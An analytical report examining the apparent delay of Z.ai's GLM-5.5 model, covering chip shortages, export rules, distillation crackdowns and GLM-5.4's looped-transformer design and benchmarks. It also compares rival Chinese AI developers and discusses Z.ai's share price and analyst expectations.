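The trial of GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model, gives an idea of how much computing it takes to serve users. Before the launch, Z.ai offered the model free under the name Ox Alpha, and LatePost reports that it handled more than 50 trillion tokens in five days. With 18 billion active parameters and two operations per parameter for each token, that comes to about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. This is as much as 10,000 H100s can do in five days of training, and almost a tenth of the middle training run for GLM-5.5. The true figure was lower, perhaps much lower, because programming tools repeatedly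 send the same text and Z.ai stores the results of processing it.

Demand then probably grew while Z.ai was training GLM-5.5. The company sold Flash at half price for the first two weeks after launch. On OpenCode, where programmers can choose among models, use of DeepSeek's V4 Flash had fallen by half after the price rise, and LatePost thought other Chinese developers could win those customers. In October, Z.ai compensated some subscribers because its model had seemed less capable for a time. Overloaded chips could have caused this, but so could other problems.

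These dates fit the missed November release much better than the rule does. But a chip shortage alone is a poor explanation for a missed deadline, since Z.ai's managers knew how many chips they had when they made the plan. Something must have turned out worse than they expected. Flash may have attracted more customers than they had planned for, or the rest of the new data centre may have opened late. Both are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

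In the summer, Morgan Stanley raised its target for Z.ai's share price from about HK$990 to HK$1,700, citing the company's growing access to computing power and its new funding, as Long Yue reports in *摩根士丹利上调目标价近72%，智谱涨超4%*. The bank's opinion counts against the idea that Z.ai was getting steadily shorter of computing power as the autumn approached. However, the bank was looking at growth over a longer period, and a company can have more chips than last year and still not have enough for a model four times as large.

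A shortage of chips for serving customers could delay the release of a finished model, but GLM-5.5 was apparently still in training in late November. If so, a shortage could have delayed it only by taking chips from training, or by leaving too few for the experiments before a large run and the reinforcement learning after it.

The remote-access rule will probably worsen the chip shortage in China. Chinese developers that lose their foreign data centres will look for chips at home, and Moonshot already plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai would then have to compete with them for the same Huawei or Hygon processors. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for some designers, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Chips take months to make, so this restriction can hardly affect a launch in early 2027. Competition for existing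 chips could affect the launch within weeks, even if Z.ai has never rented chips abroad.

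## GLM-5.4, the smaller model released first

Z.ai released a new flagship, GLM-5.4, in November 2026. It has about 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the number planned for GLM-5.5, and Z.ai made it by reworking the base model it had finished in January. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, customers already have much of what GLM-5.5 was supposed to offer, but Z.ai has published very little evidence for the claim.

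### The release

GLM-5.4 appeared around midday on 23 November in the model menu of Z.ai's GLM Coding Plan. According to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), the menu listed image understanding, which GLM-5.3 lacks, and a million-token context window. Z.ai officially announced the model later that day.

Z.ai held back the API, which other companies use to build the model into their software, until it had finished a safety assessment, Luo reported in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026). The API opened on 2 December at the previous model's price, according to IT Home's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

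Z.ai did not release the weights at launch. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company's promise to release them "after completing necessary safety hardening". Z.ai released GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but it is not known whether GLM-5.4 will get the same terms. Z.ai may be worried about hacking. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, it wrote that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew faster than expected during post-training, and GLM-5.4 is a stronger model from the same line.

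### How a looped transformer works

Almost all large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer revises the list, partly based on the lists for earlier tokens, and the model uses the final list to predict the next token. A token goes through each layer once in an ordinary transformer, but in a looped transformer it goes through some of the layers several times, with the same parameters each time.

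A model with 20 layers of a billion parameters each does about 40 billion operations per token, two for each parameter, if it runs the layers once. To run them three times, the program feeds the output of layer 20 back into layer 1 twice. Each token then goes through 60 layers and takes 120 billion operations, but the model still has only 20 billion parameters, which fill 20 gigabytes at one byte each. An ordinary 60-layer model would do the same amount of arithmetic but need 60 gigabytes.

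The two models are not equally capable, however. If F is the block of 20 layers and x is the input, the looped model computes F(F(F(x))), while the ordinary model computes H(G(F(x))) with three different blocks. Each of the ordinary model's blocks can learn a separate job, and together they have three times as much room for facts. The looped model's single block has to be useful on all three passes.

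Looping should therefore help most with problems that take many steps, each depending on the one before, and least with questions that depend on stored knowledge. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter article that describes Z.ai's blog post in detail, reports the company's view that large software projects, mechanical design and long chains of reasoning need more computation per token rather than more stored knowledge.

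The idea goes back to a 2018 design called the Universal Transformer. Three days before GLM-5.4 came out, the American company Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token. The company said this let the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens, especially in programming.

The main drawback is in training. Looped models trained from scratch have tended to do worse than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation, as Z.ai acknowledges. One reason may be that if every token takes three times as much computation, as in the example, the same total covers only a third as many tokens. Z.ai avoided most of this problem by starting from the finished GLM-5 base and converting it through further training. Other researchers had already used the same method for a 40-billion-parameter coding model.

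### What Z.ai changed in the GLM-5 base

GLM-5.4 has 78 layers. According to Maier, the first 26 run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once, so each token goes through 106 layers. If every layer takes about the same amount of computation, that is 36% more than running each layer once. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, so GLM-5.4 should use roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 54 billion. Kimi K3, the best-known Chinese model in the size class GLM-5.4 is supposed to match, has 104 billion, so GLM-5.4 does about half as much computation per token.

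A trained model does not take well to having its middle layers repeated. At first, the numbers in each token's list grew from one pass to the next, and the later layers received inputs unlike anything in their training. Z.ai added a gate, a small component that determines how much of each pass's result to keep. In simplified form:

new list = old list + gate × update

With a gate value of 0.2, the model keeps a fifth of the update. Z.ai found that the trained model makes small changes on the first pass and full ones on the second, with larger first-pass changes for difficult tokens.

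Memory was another problem. A transformer stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. A simple loop would store a second set for every repeated layer, which would take a lot of memory with a million tokens of context. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reuses the stored results that the first pass selected and adds its own only for the latest 128 tokens. It also reuses the first pass's choice of which earlier tokens to consult, which Z.ai says works almost as well as having the second pass choose again.

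### The evidence for "2T-3T" performance

Z.ai's announcement included no test scores for GLM-5.4. The company did publish a controlled comparison on a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters and the same basic architecture. It trained one version with the loop and one without, and gave the looped version about 10% more computation in total. These are the scores that Maier reports:

| Test | What it measures | Without loop | With loop | Gain |
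|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 |

The gain is largest in mathematics and much smaller on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if looping adds reasoning steps but not knowledge. The extra 10% of computation probably accounts for some of the improvement, but hardly all of it. However, the unlooped version was weak at mathematics. It solved an average of about six of the 30 problems in AIME25, and the looped version solved about nine. A model that already solves nearly all of them has much less room to improve. Z.ai says it also tested the method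 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 750 billion parameters, but it published no figures for those sizes.

Z.ai's developer documentation compares GLM-5.4 only with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of the comparisons, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. Excluding ties, it won about 69%, a clear improvement. But Z.ai does not specify the tasks, how many there were or who judged the results, and beating a model of the same size is no evidence that GLM-5.4 can match one four times as large.

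The claim is also hard to test because "the level of a 2-to-3-trillion-parameter model" isn't a fixed standard. GLM-5.3 scored ten points higher than GLM-5 on the Artificial Analysis index with no more parameters. A fair test would at least need a specific model for comparison, and the obvious choice is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index, with 60% of the weight on tests that have private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Yang (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that GLM-5.3 scored 32, compared with 60 on the version used in August. The October results do not include GLM-5.4, which came out four weeks after the new index. It would have to score 14 points higher than GLM-5.3 to match Kimi K3.1 Pro.

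A good result on one test would not show that a model is strong overall. DeepSeek's lighter V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, in which a software project's maintainers judge whether they would accept a model's changes, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%. But on the index as a whole, the DeepSeek model was level with GLM-5.3 and 14 points behind Kimi.

People who tried GLM-5.4 before its release found it better overall than Kimi's K3.1 Pro, according to The Paper's report on Eastmoney. This is the only direct comparison with Kimi, and the report does not identify the testers or describe what they tested.

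Reviewers with no known connection to Z.ai had mixed impressions. Leiphone's *实测GLM-5.4* rated GLM-5.4 above OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in creative programming tasks, including a city at night and the layout of a game's controls. Willison gave GLM-5.4 his usual informal test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle in code, and found the results about as good as GLM-5.3's, though the bicycle didn't look as if it could steer.

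The most common complaint is about speed. TMTPost's *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考* is subtitled, roughly, "it really does think a lot, and it really is slow to get work done". In coding tests that Maier cites from the technology site TechRepublic, GLM-5.4 took about four times as long as a competing model when both were set to maximum effort. Z.ai had warned that the model easily slips into very long reasoning, but said the extra reflection and self-correction kept improving its results.

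Looping probably made GLM-5.4 better at reasoning than GLM-5.3, but nobody has shown that it performs like a model of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Once the weights are public, researchers can compare it with Kimi under equal conditions.

### Stopgap or planned model

Two days before the release, Kuai Keji suggested that GLM-5.4 was the lighter next-generation model that Morgan Stanley had mentioned in an earlier research note. If so, Z.ai had been planning a smaller model alongside its 3-trillion-parameter flagship, and the release of GLM-5.4 is not a sign of trouble. But the connection is Kuai Keji's guess, and the article neither quotes the note nor gives its date.

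The model's development time is better evidence of a plan. A member of Z.ai's operations team said the company had been scaling up both model size and looping for the past three months, according to TechNode. That work would have begun in late August, well before Z.ai could have missed a November deadline. Z.ai also tried the method on three smaller models, which would have been hard to do in a few weeks of emergency work. The name is weaker evidence. People were already talking about GLM-5.5 in July, when GLM-5.2 was the newest model, which left room for a 5.3 and a 5.4.

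Other facts also suggest that GLM-5.4 was a stopgap. When Tang described in August what Z.ai had planned for its old base model, he listed GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 but not 5.4. Kuai Keji's summary of the leaked October notes presented GLM-5.5 as the next release. By 23 November, Z.ai had gone 101 days without a new model, and a month had passed since it promised subscribers one.

GLM-5.4 also filled the gap with little computation. If the conversion took 10% of the computation used for the GLM-5 base, as the experiment on the small model might suggest, it would have needed about 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do that in two days, compared with 56 days for the middle estimate of GLM-5.5's pre-training. Post-training would have taken longer, but the chips used for GLM-5.4's pre-training are very unlikely to have delayed GLM-5.5.

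Both explanations are probably partly right, in that Z.ai developed GLM-5.4 deliberately and its release became more important when GLM-5.5 wasn't ready. The order of the releases is still odd. If GLM-5.5 had come out at the start of November, as the leaked notes predicted, GLM-5.4 would have come out about three weeks after a model four times its size. Z.ai may never have meant to sell GLM-5.4 as a flagship, or may have planned to release it earlier in the autumn.

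In the second case, GLM-5.4 was also late, which would help narrow down the cause. GLM-5.4 did not need a new base model, so a problem in the 3-trillion-parameter training run could not have delayed it directly, but a shortage of chips or post-training data could have delayed both models.

Z.ai also said in its announcement that its next model would be significantly larger and would arrive soon, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). It did not name the model, and "soon" could cover a launch early in 2027. But a listed company that already expected a long delay would have had good reason to leave this out, so the statement fits better with the December target that Lü reported the same day.

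### Whether Z.ai still needs GLM-5.5

Some brokers see looping as a way round the chip shortage. CFi's *智谱GLM-5.4 Loop架构突破 参数不增性能跃升* (2026), an item on a Chinese investor site, summarises research notes in which brokers argue that the design makes Chinese developers less dependent on adding parameters.

This is true of memory, since GLM-5.4's weights take up a quarter as much as those of a 3-trillion-parameter model, but doubtful for computation. Each token takes up to 36% more computation than in GLM-5.3, so GLM-5.4 might have to finish a task with about 26% fewer tokens to use no more computation overall. Looping saved between 2% and about 15% in the experiment on the small model, and reviewers' complaints about long reasoning suggest that GLM-5.4 uses more tokens, not fewer. The price per token has stayed the same, so customers also pay more per task when the model writes more tokens.

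Looping also does little for knowledge, because running the same layers again does not supply what the model never learned. A base model four times as large has room for many more facts and for more knowledge of rare programming libraries and less common languages. GLM-5.4 is also not a substitute for the combined text-and-image training planned for GLM-5.5, because Z.ai probably added image reading to the old base afterwards.

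Z.ai could also build a larger model with a loop. If it looped the same share of layers in GLM-5.5 as in GLM-5.4 from the start of pre-training, the middle estimate for that stage would rise from 56 days to about 76, enough to move a November release to December. The leaked notes are evidence against this, because they describe an architecture designed for fast training and use, and looping slows both. Z.ai could instead add the loop to the finished base model, as it did with GLM-5.4. That would take much less time, and Z.ai could do it after GLM-5.5's first release.

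## How other Chinese developers fared, and what the delay costs Z.ai

If American limits held up GLM-5.5, they should have slowed other Chinese developers too. Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax all released upgraded models in October, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards, so there was no general slowdown in upgrades. But none of the three released a new, larger base model in the autumn, the kind of project that ran late at Z.ai. Investors showed little reaction to the delay. Z.ai's shares rose 19% the day after Reuters' article, when most technology shares in Hong Kong were rising.

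### Moonshot's schedule

Moonshot is the closest comparison because it already has a model about as large as GLM-5.5. It has released a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. An upgrade, K3.1 Pro, came out in the week before 29 October, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). That was about 14 weeks after K3, almost exactly as long as Z.ai took to get from GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.4.

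At its usual pace, Moonshot would release Kimi K4 in January 2027, so the model was not due in November. The Reuters report, as printed by The Business Times, gives Moonshot's forecast that the interval between major releases will grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That would put K4 in the middle of 2027. A total loss is close to a worst case, since the remote-access rule still allows small rentals and lets data centres apply for licences.

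Moonshot has more to lose from the rule than Z.ai does. Cornelißen, citing The Information, writes that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for K3's development. Charlene Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot was planning in July to make K4 significantly larger than K3 and was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Constantin, Moonshot has since stepped up its efforts to rent capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies.

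If the loss of foreign chips were the main problem, it should hurt Moonshot more than Z.ai, which has its own data centre with Chinese chips. It is too early to tell whether it has, because GLM-5.5 was due two months before Moonshot's K4, so any trouble would have shown up at Z.ai first.

Moonshot's history suggests that Z.ai's plan was ambitious. K2 and K2.5 both have about a trillion parameters, so Moonshot took a full year to get from that size to K3, which is 2.7 times as large. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and planned to release a model four times as large nine months later, in November. A release in March 2027 would extend the gap to 13 months, roughly what Moonshot needed for a smaller increase. This is only one case, but it makes a delay of a few months look fairly ordinary.

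### Moonshot and distillation

The insider who told Reuters about Moonshot's switch to Google's and Meta's models attributed it partly to the safeguards and partly to the two companies' latest releases, which had made their models attractive substitutes.

Other Chinese developers were affected too. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many of them are turning to Gemini, Google's family of models. If Z.ai could do the same, the safeguards might have delayed it only by the weeks needed to collect new data. Nobody has reported whether Z.ai turned to Gemini.

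How much Moonshot depended on distillation is also disputed. After US officials accused it of intellectual property theft in July, Moonshot denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who said the US claim lacked evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations. If they are right, blocking distillation should not delay K4 by much, and the insider's complaint to Reuters is harder to explain.

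The October Reuters article, however, relays a report that K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash both benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. If the report is right, distillation was still helping Chinese models released in the second half of October. The two companies may have collected their data before OpenAI tightened its defences, but in that case Z.ai, which planned a November release, had much the same opportunity.

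### DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 17 October. MiniMax released M3.1 Flash within a few days of that, according to Kuai Keji. Including K3.1 Pro, Chinese developers released three models in little more than a week, while Anthropic was reporting that distillers were getting far less data.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) names DeepSeek alongside Z.ai as a company whose flagship model is delayed. This looks like a mistake, since Reuters described delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, and it should not count as evidence that a third model is late.

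MiniMax had a larger model, M3 Pro, on the way. JPMorgan expected MiniMax to release it in November, according to a summary of the bank's 4 November research note by the financial news service Zhitong Caijing. Because this was the bank's forecast, a later release would not prove that MiniMax had fallen behind its own plan.

Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling on a far larger scale than anyone else, so the safeguards should have hurt Alibaba most. But the Alibaba model that Yicai lists among the summer's releases, Qwen3.8-27B, came out in the second week of August, before the strongest safeguards. It is also small, with 27 billion parameters judging by its name. Its release is therefore not evidence either way on whether Alibaba slowed down in the autumn.

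The comparison is weak for other reasons too. It covers at most five companies, including Z.ai, and they differ in how many foreign chips they rent, how much they distil and how large an advance they are attempting. The new safeguards and the chip rule came within three months of each other, so even a clear slowdown would not show which one caused it. The upgrades, unlike GLM-5.5, also did not need a new base model.

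Still, upgrades are a reasonable test of the distillation claim, because they depend on post-training. The October releases are some evidence against the idea that safeguards alone could hold up a flagship for months. They provide almost no evidence about the chip rule, which took effect weeks later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* may prove right about the combined effect of the two limits, but its headline is a prediction. The first real test of that prediction will be whether K4 appears in January.

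### How far Chinese models are behind

A general slowdown should eventually widen the gap between Chinese and American models. Researchers usually measure this gap in months. They look up when a closed model, one whose developer doesn't release the weights, first matched the score of today's best open model. If that was in September and it is now December, the gap is three months.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three months behind closed models on 3 December 2026. He used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. His result describes the gap between China and the United States only because the best open model happens to be Chinese, and it leaves out models that American developers have built but not released.

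*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 16 October, reported a wider gap. The two figures don't show that Chinese developers halved the gap in seven weeks, because Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity and K3.1 Pro had not come out yet. Moonshot has since deliberately limited that model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). A new measurement could therefore show a wide gap in cybersecurity even if Moonshot had kept up in everything else.

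The largest figure in circulation comes from the headline of a Tom's Hardware article by Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It says that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months", which is a forecast and an upper limit. Raschka's figure can lead to the same number, because a gap measured in this way grows by one month every month until a better open model comes out. Three months in early December would become nine in early June 2027, about when K4 would arrive if Moonshot lost all its overseas chips. This calculation assumes that no Chinese developer beats K3.1 Pro during that half-year, and Ahmed may have reached the figure differently.

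GLM-5.5 is one of the models that could prevent that. If it beats K3.1 Pro, a December release would narrow the gap. Delaying it until the end of March would let the gap grow to nearly seven months first.

### The share price around 26 November

Z.ai's shares had lost most of their value before anyone reported the delay. They fell 89%, from a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June to a close of HK$319 on 24 November, according to Zhang Beibei (2026), in *GLM-5.4 之后，智谱离赚钱近了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. That was still 2.7 times the January offer price.

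On 17 July, the day Moonshot released K3, Z.ai's shares fell by 28.5%, their largest fall of the summer. JRJ's *刚刚，智谱股价跌近28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* (2026) also mentions a general slump in AI shares that day, a large sale of new Z.ai shares less than a week earlier and the end of a lock-up period, during which early investors could not sell. In August, Yicai added that Z.ai and MiniMax were losing their scarcity value. When they listed, they were the only pure AI model developers that investors could buy in Hong Kong, but by August Moonshot and StepFun were preparing to list there too.

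News of the delay reached investors on 26 November, either after the market closed or shortly before. The earliest known copy of the Reuters story, in The News International, is timestamped 17:02 Hong Kong time, about an hour after trading ended, but Reuters itself may have published it a little earlier. TMTPost reports that Z.ai's shares finished the day up more than 8%.

The steep fall the day before does not necessarily point to a leak. China Securities Network's *恒生指数收跌1.14% 恒生科技指数跌2.56%* (2026) lists even larger losses for the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX and the chipmaker Hua Hong, neither of which has anything to do with GLM-5.5's schedule.

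Z.ai's shares rose more than 19% on 27 November, the first full trading day after the article, according to Chen Pengcheng's *恒生科技指数大涨6.45%，光通信、PCB、芯片股涨幅居前* (2026). CNFOL attributed the day's rally to measures to steady the market from a meeting of China's State Council that afternoon. AI shares were already rising that morning, which *21st Century Business Herald* linked to a plan to add AI computing and semiconductor companies to the Hang Seng Tech Index, Hong Kong's main index of technology shares.

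MiniMax is a useful comparison because it is in the same business and Reuters did not report a delay to any of its models. The table compares the two companies on these days and on three others. The figures for 13 November are from Zeng Zijian (2026), *港股持续低迷 恒科跌超3% 智谱又创新低了！*; those for 16 November are from JRJ; and those for 3 December are from Ma Yuan (2026), *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*. The sources round the companies' figures down to whole percentages.

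| Date | Z.ai | MiniMax | Hang Seng Tech Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | −10% | −8% | −3.02% |
| 16 November | −13% | −18% | −0.30% |
| 25 November | −15% | −13% | −2.56% |
| 26 November | +8% | +7% | +1.16% |
| 27 November | +19% | +18% | +6.45% |
| 3 December | +3% | +19% | −0.64% |

From 25 to 27 November, Z.ai's shares rose about 9% and MiniMax's about 10%. Z.ai did not lag well behind MiniMax on 27 November, as would be expected if the article had badly frightened its shareholders. The article could still have had a small effect that this comparison misses, because the two shares can move very differently, as they did on 3 December, and investors had had a night to read Kuai Keji's report that a Z.ai executive had denied the delay.

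Investors may also have worked out that the model was delayed. The leaked October notes had promised a release by early November, and Z.ai's shares fell sharply in the middle of the month. But MiniMax's shares fell slightly more than Z.ai's over 13 and 16 November combined, and Zeng attributes much of the fall on 13 November to a slump in AI shares abroad.

Z.ai's shares fell by 6.2% on 24 November, the day after it released GLM-5.4, while the Hang Seng Tech Index lost 1.2%, according to National Business Daily's *香港恒生指数收跌0.73% 恒生科技指数跌1.17%* (2026). This was the market's clearest reaction to something the company did. In June, the shares had risen by 32% on the first trading day after GLM-5.2 came out. Some investors may have taken the release of a smaller model to mean that the larger one was not coming soon, though by then they had grown used to new versions of GLM.

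### What analysts expected

Analysts had been waiting for a bigger model since the summer. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, Goldman Sachs called it a major step for Chinese AI but kept its neutral rating on the stock. Yicai attributed the fall in Z.ai's share price partly to investors who had hoped for a larger flagship model instead of another upgrade.

On 4 November, JPMorgan said the market was too pessimistic about Chinese AI developers and named Z.ai its first choice among them. It expected "GLM-5.5/GLM-6" in November and thought the release would be the next event to lift the shares. The bank evidently did not know the model's name, so the date may not have come from Z.ai.

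No broker is known to have changed its rating or target price because of Reuters' article. Brokers' targets deserve limited weight anyway, since the HK$1,800 target JPMorgan set in August was more than five times the share price three months later.

### What rested on a new flagship

JPMorgan's argument for Z.ai depends on the company regularly releasing leading models. The bank thinks a developer with one of the best models can raise that model's price while attracting thriftier customers with a cheap one, and that most of the industry's profit will go to the few companies that can keep doing this. GLM-5.4 sells at the same price as GLM-5.3. If Z.ai hoped to charge more for GLM-5.5, it has to wait.

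The direct loss of revenue is probably modest. Z.ai's online platform brought in about 138 million yuan a month in the first half of 2026. If GLM-5.5 had raised that by a quarter, each month of delay would cost about 34 million yuan, a tenth of the company's monthly spending on research and development. Revenue has probably grown since, and customers who leave for K3.1 Pro may not come back, so the cost could be several times higher. Even that would be small compared with the HK$31.4 billion Z.ai raised in July, mainly for research, computing power and expansion.

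Raising money again would be much harder. In July, Z.ai sold 19.8 million new shares, about 4% of its Hong Kong-listed shares, at HK$1,588 each. At a share price of HK$319, it would have to sell about 98 million to raise the same amount. A successful flagship could lift the share price and so reduce the number of shares Z.ai would have to sell, a benefit worth far more to the company than a few months of extra sales.

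Whether GLM-5.5 comes out in December or March matters because another lock-up ends on 8 January 2027, when shareholders from before the flotation become free to sell nearly 40% of the company. Zhang calls this one of the main pressures on the share price, and notes that a plan to buy back up to HK$4 billion of shares, announced on 10 November, had not stopped the fall. A December release would let those shareholders judge the model before deciding whether to sell, but if it slips into the first quarter, many of them will have to decide without it.

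A launch might not please all investors. Zhang's best case for the shares is that GLM-5.5 reuses the old base model with a loop, as GLM-5.4 did, because this would show that Z.ai can keep improving without paying for another huge training run. Zhang's worst case includes a return to pre-training from scratch, yet Z.ai announced a new and much larger base model in August, and the investors in Yicai's account wanted one. The disagreement is about money. Z.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, fell from 50% to 26.4% in a year, even though the margin of its online platform rose from slightly below zero to 24.6%. Zhang doubts that any new model will help the shares for long while the company's losses keep growing with its sales.

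How much the delay hurts Z.ai's competitive position depends on Moonshot. If Moonshot releases K4 in January, a GLM-5.5 released in March will have to beat a model designed to be significantly larger than K3. If Moonshot loses its foreign chips and K4 slips to the middle of 2027, Z.ai could release GLM-5.5 four months late and still have a few months to sell it against K3.1 Pro.
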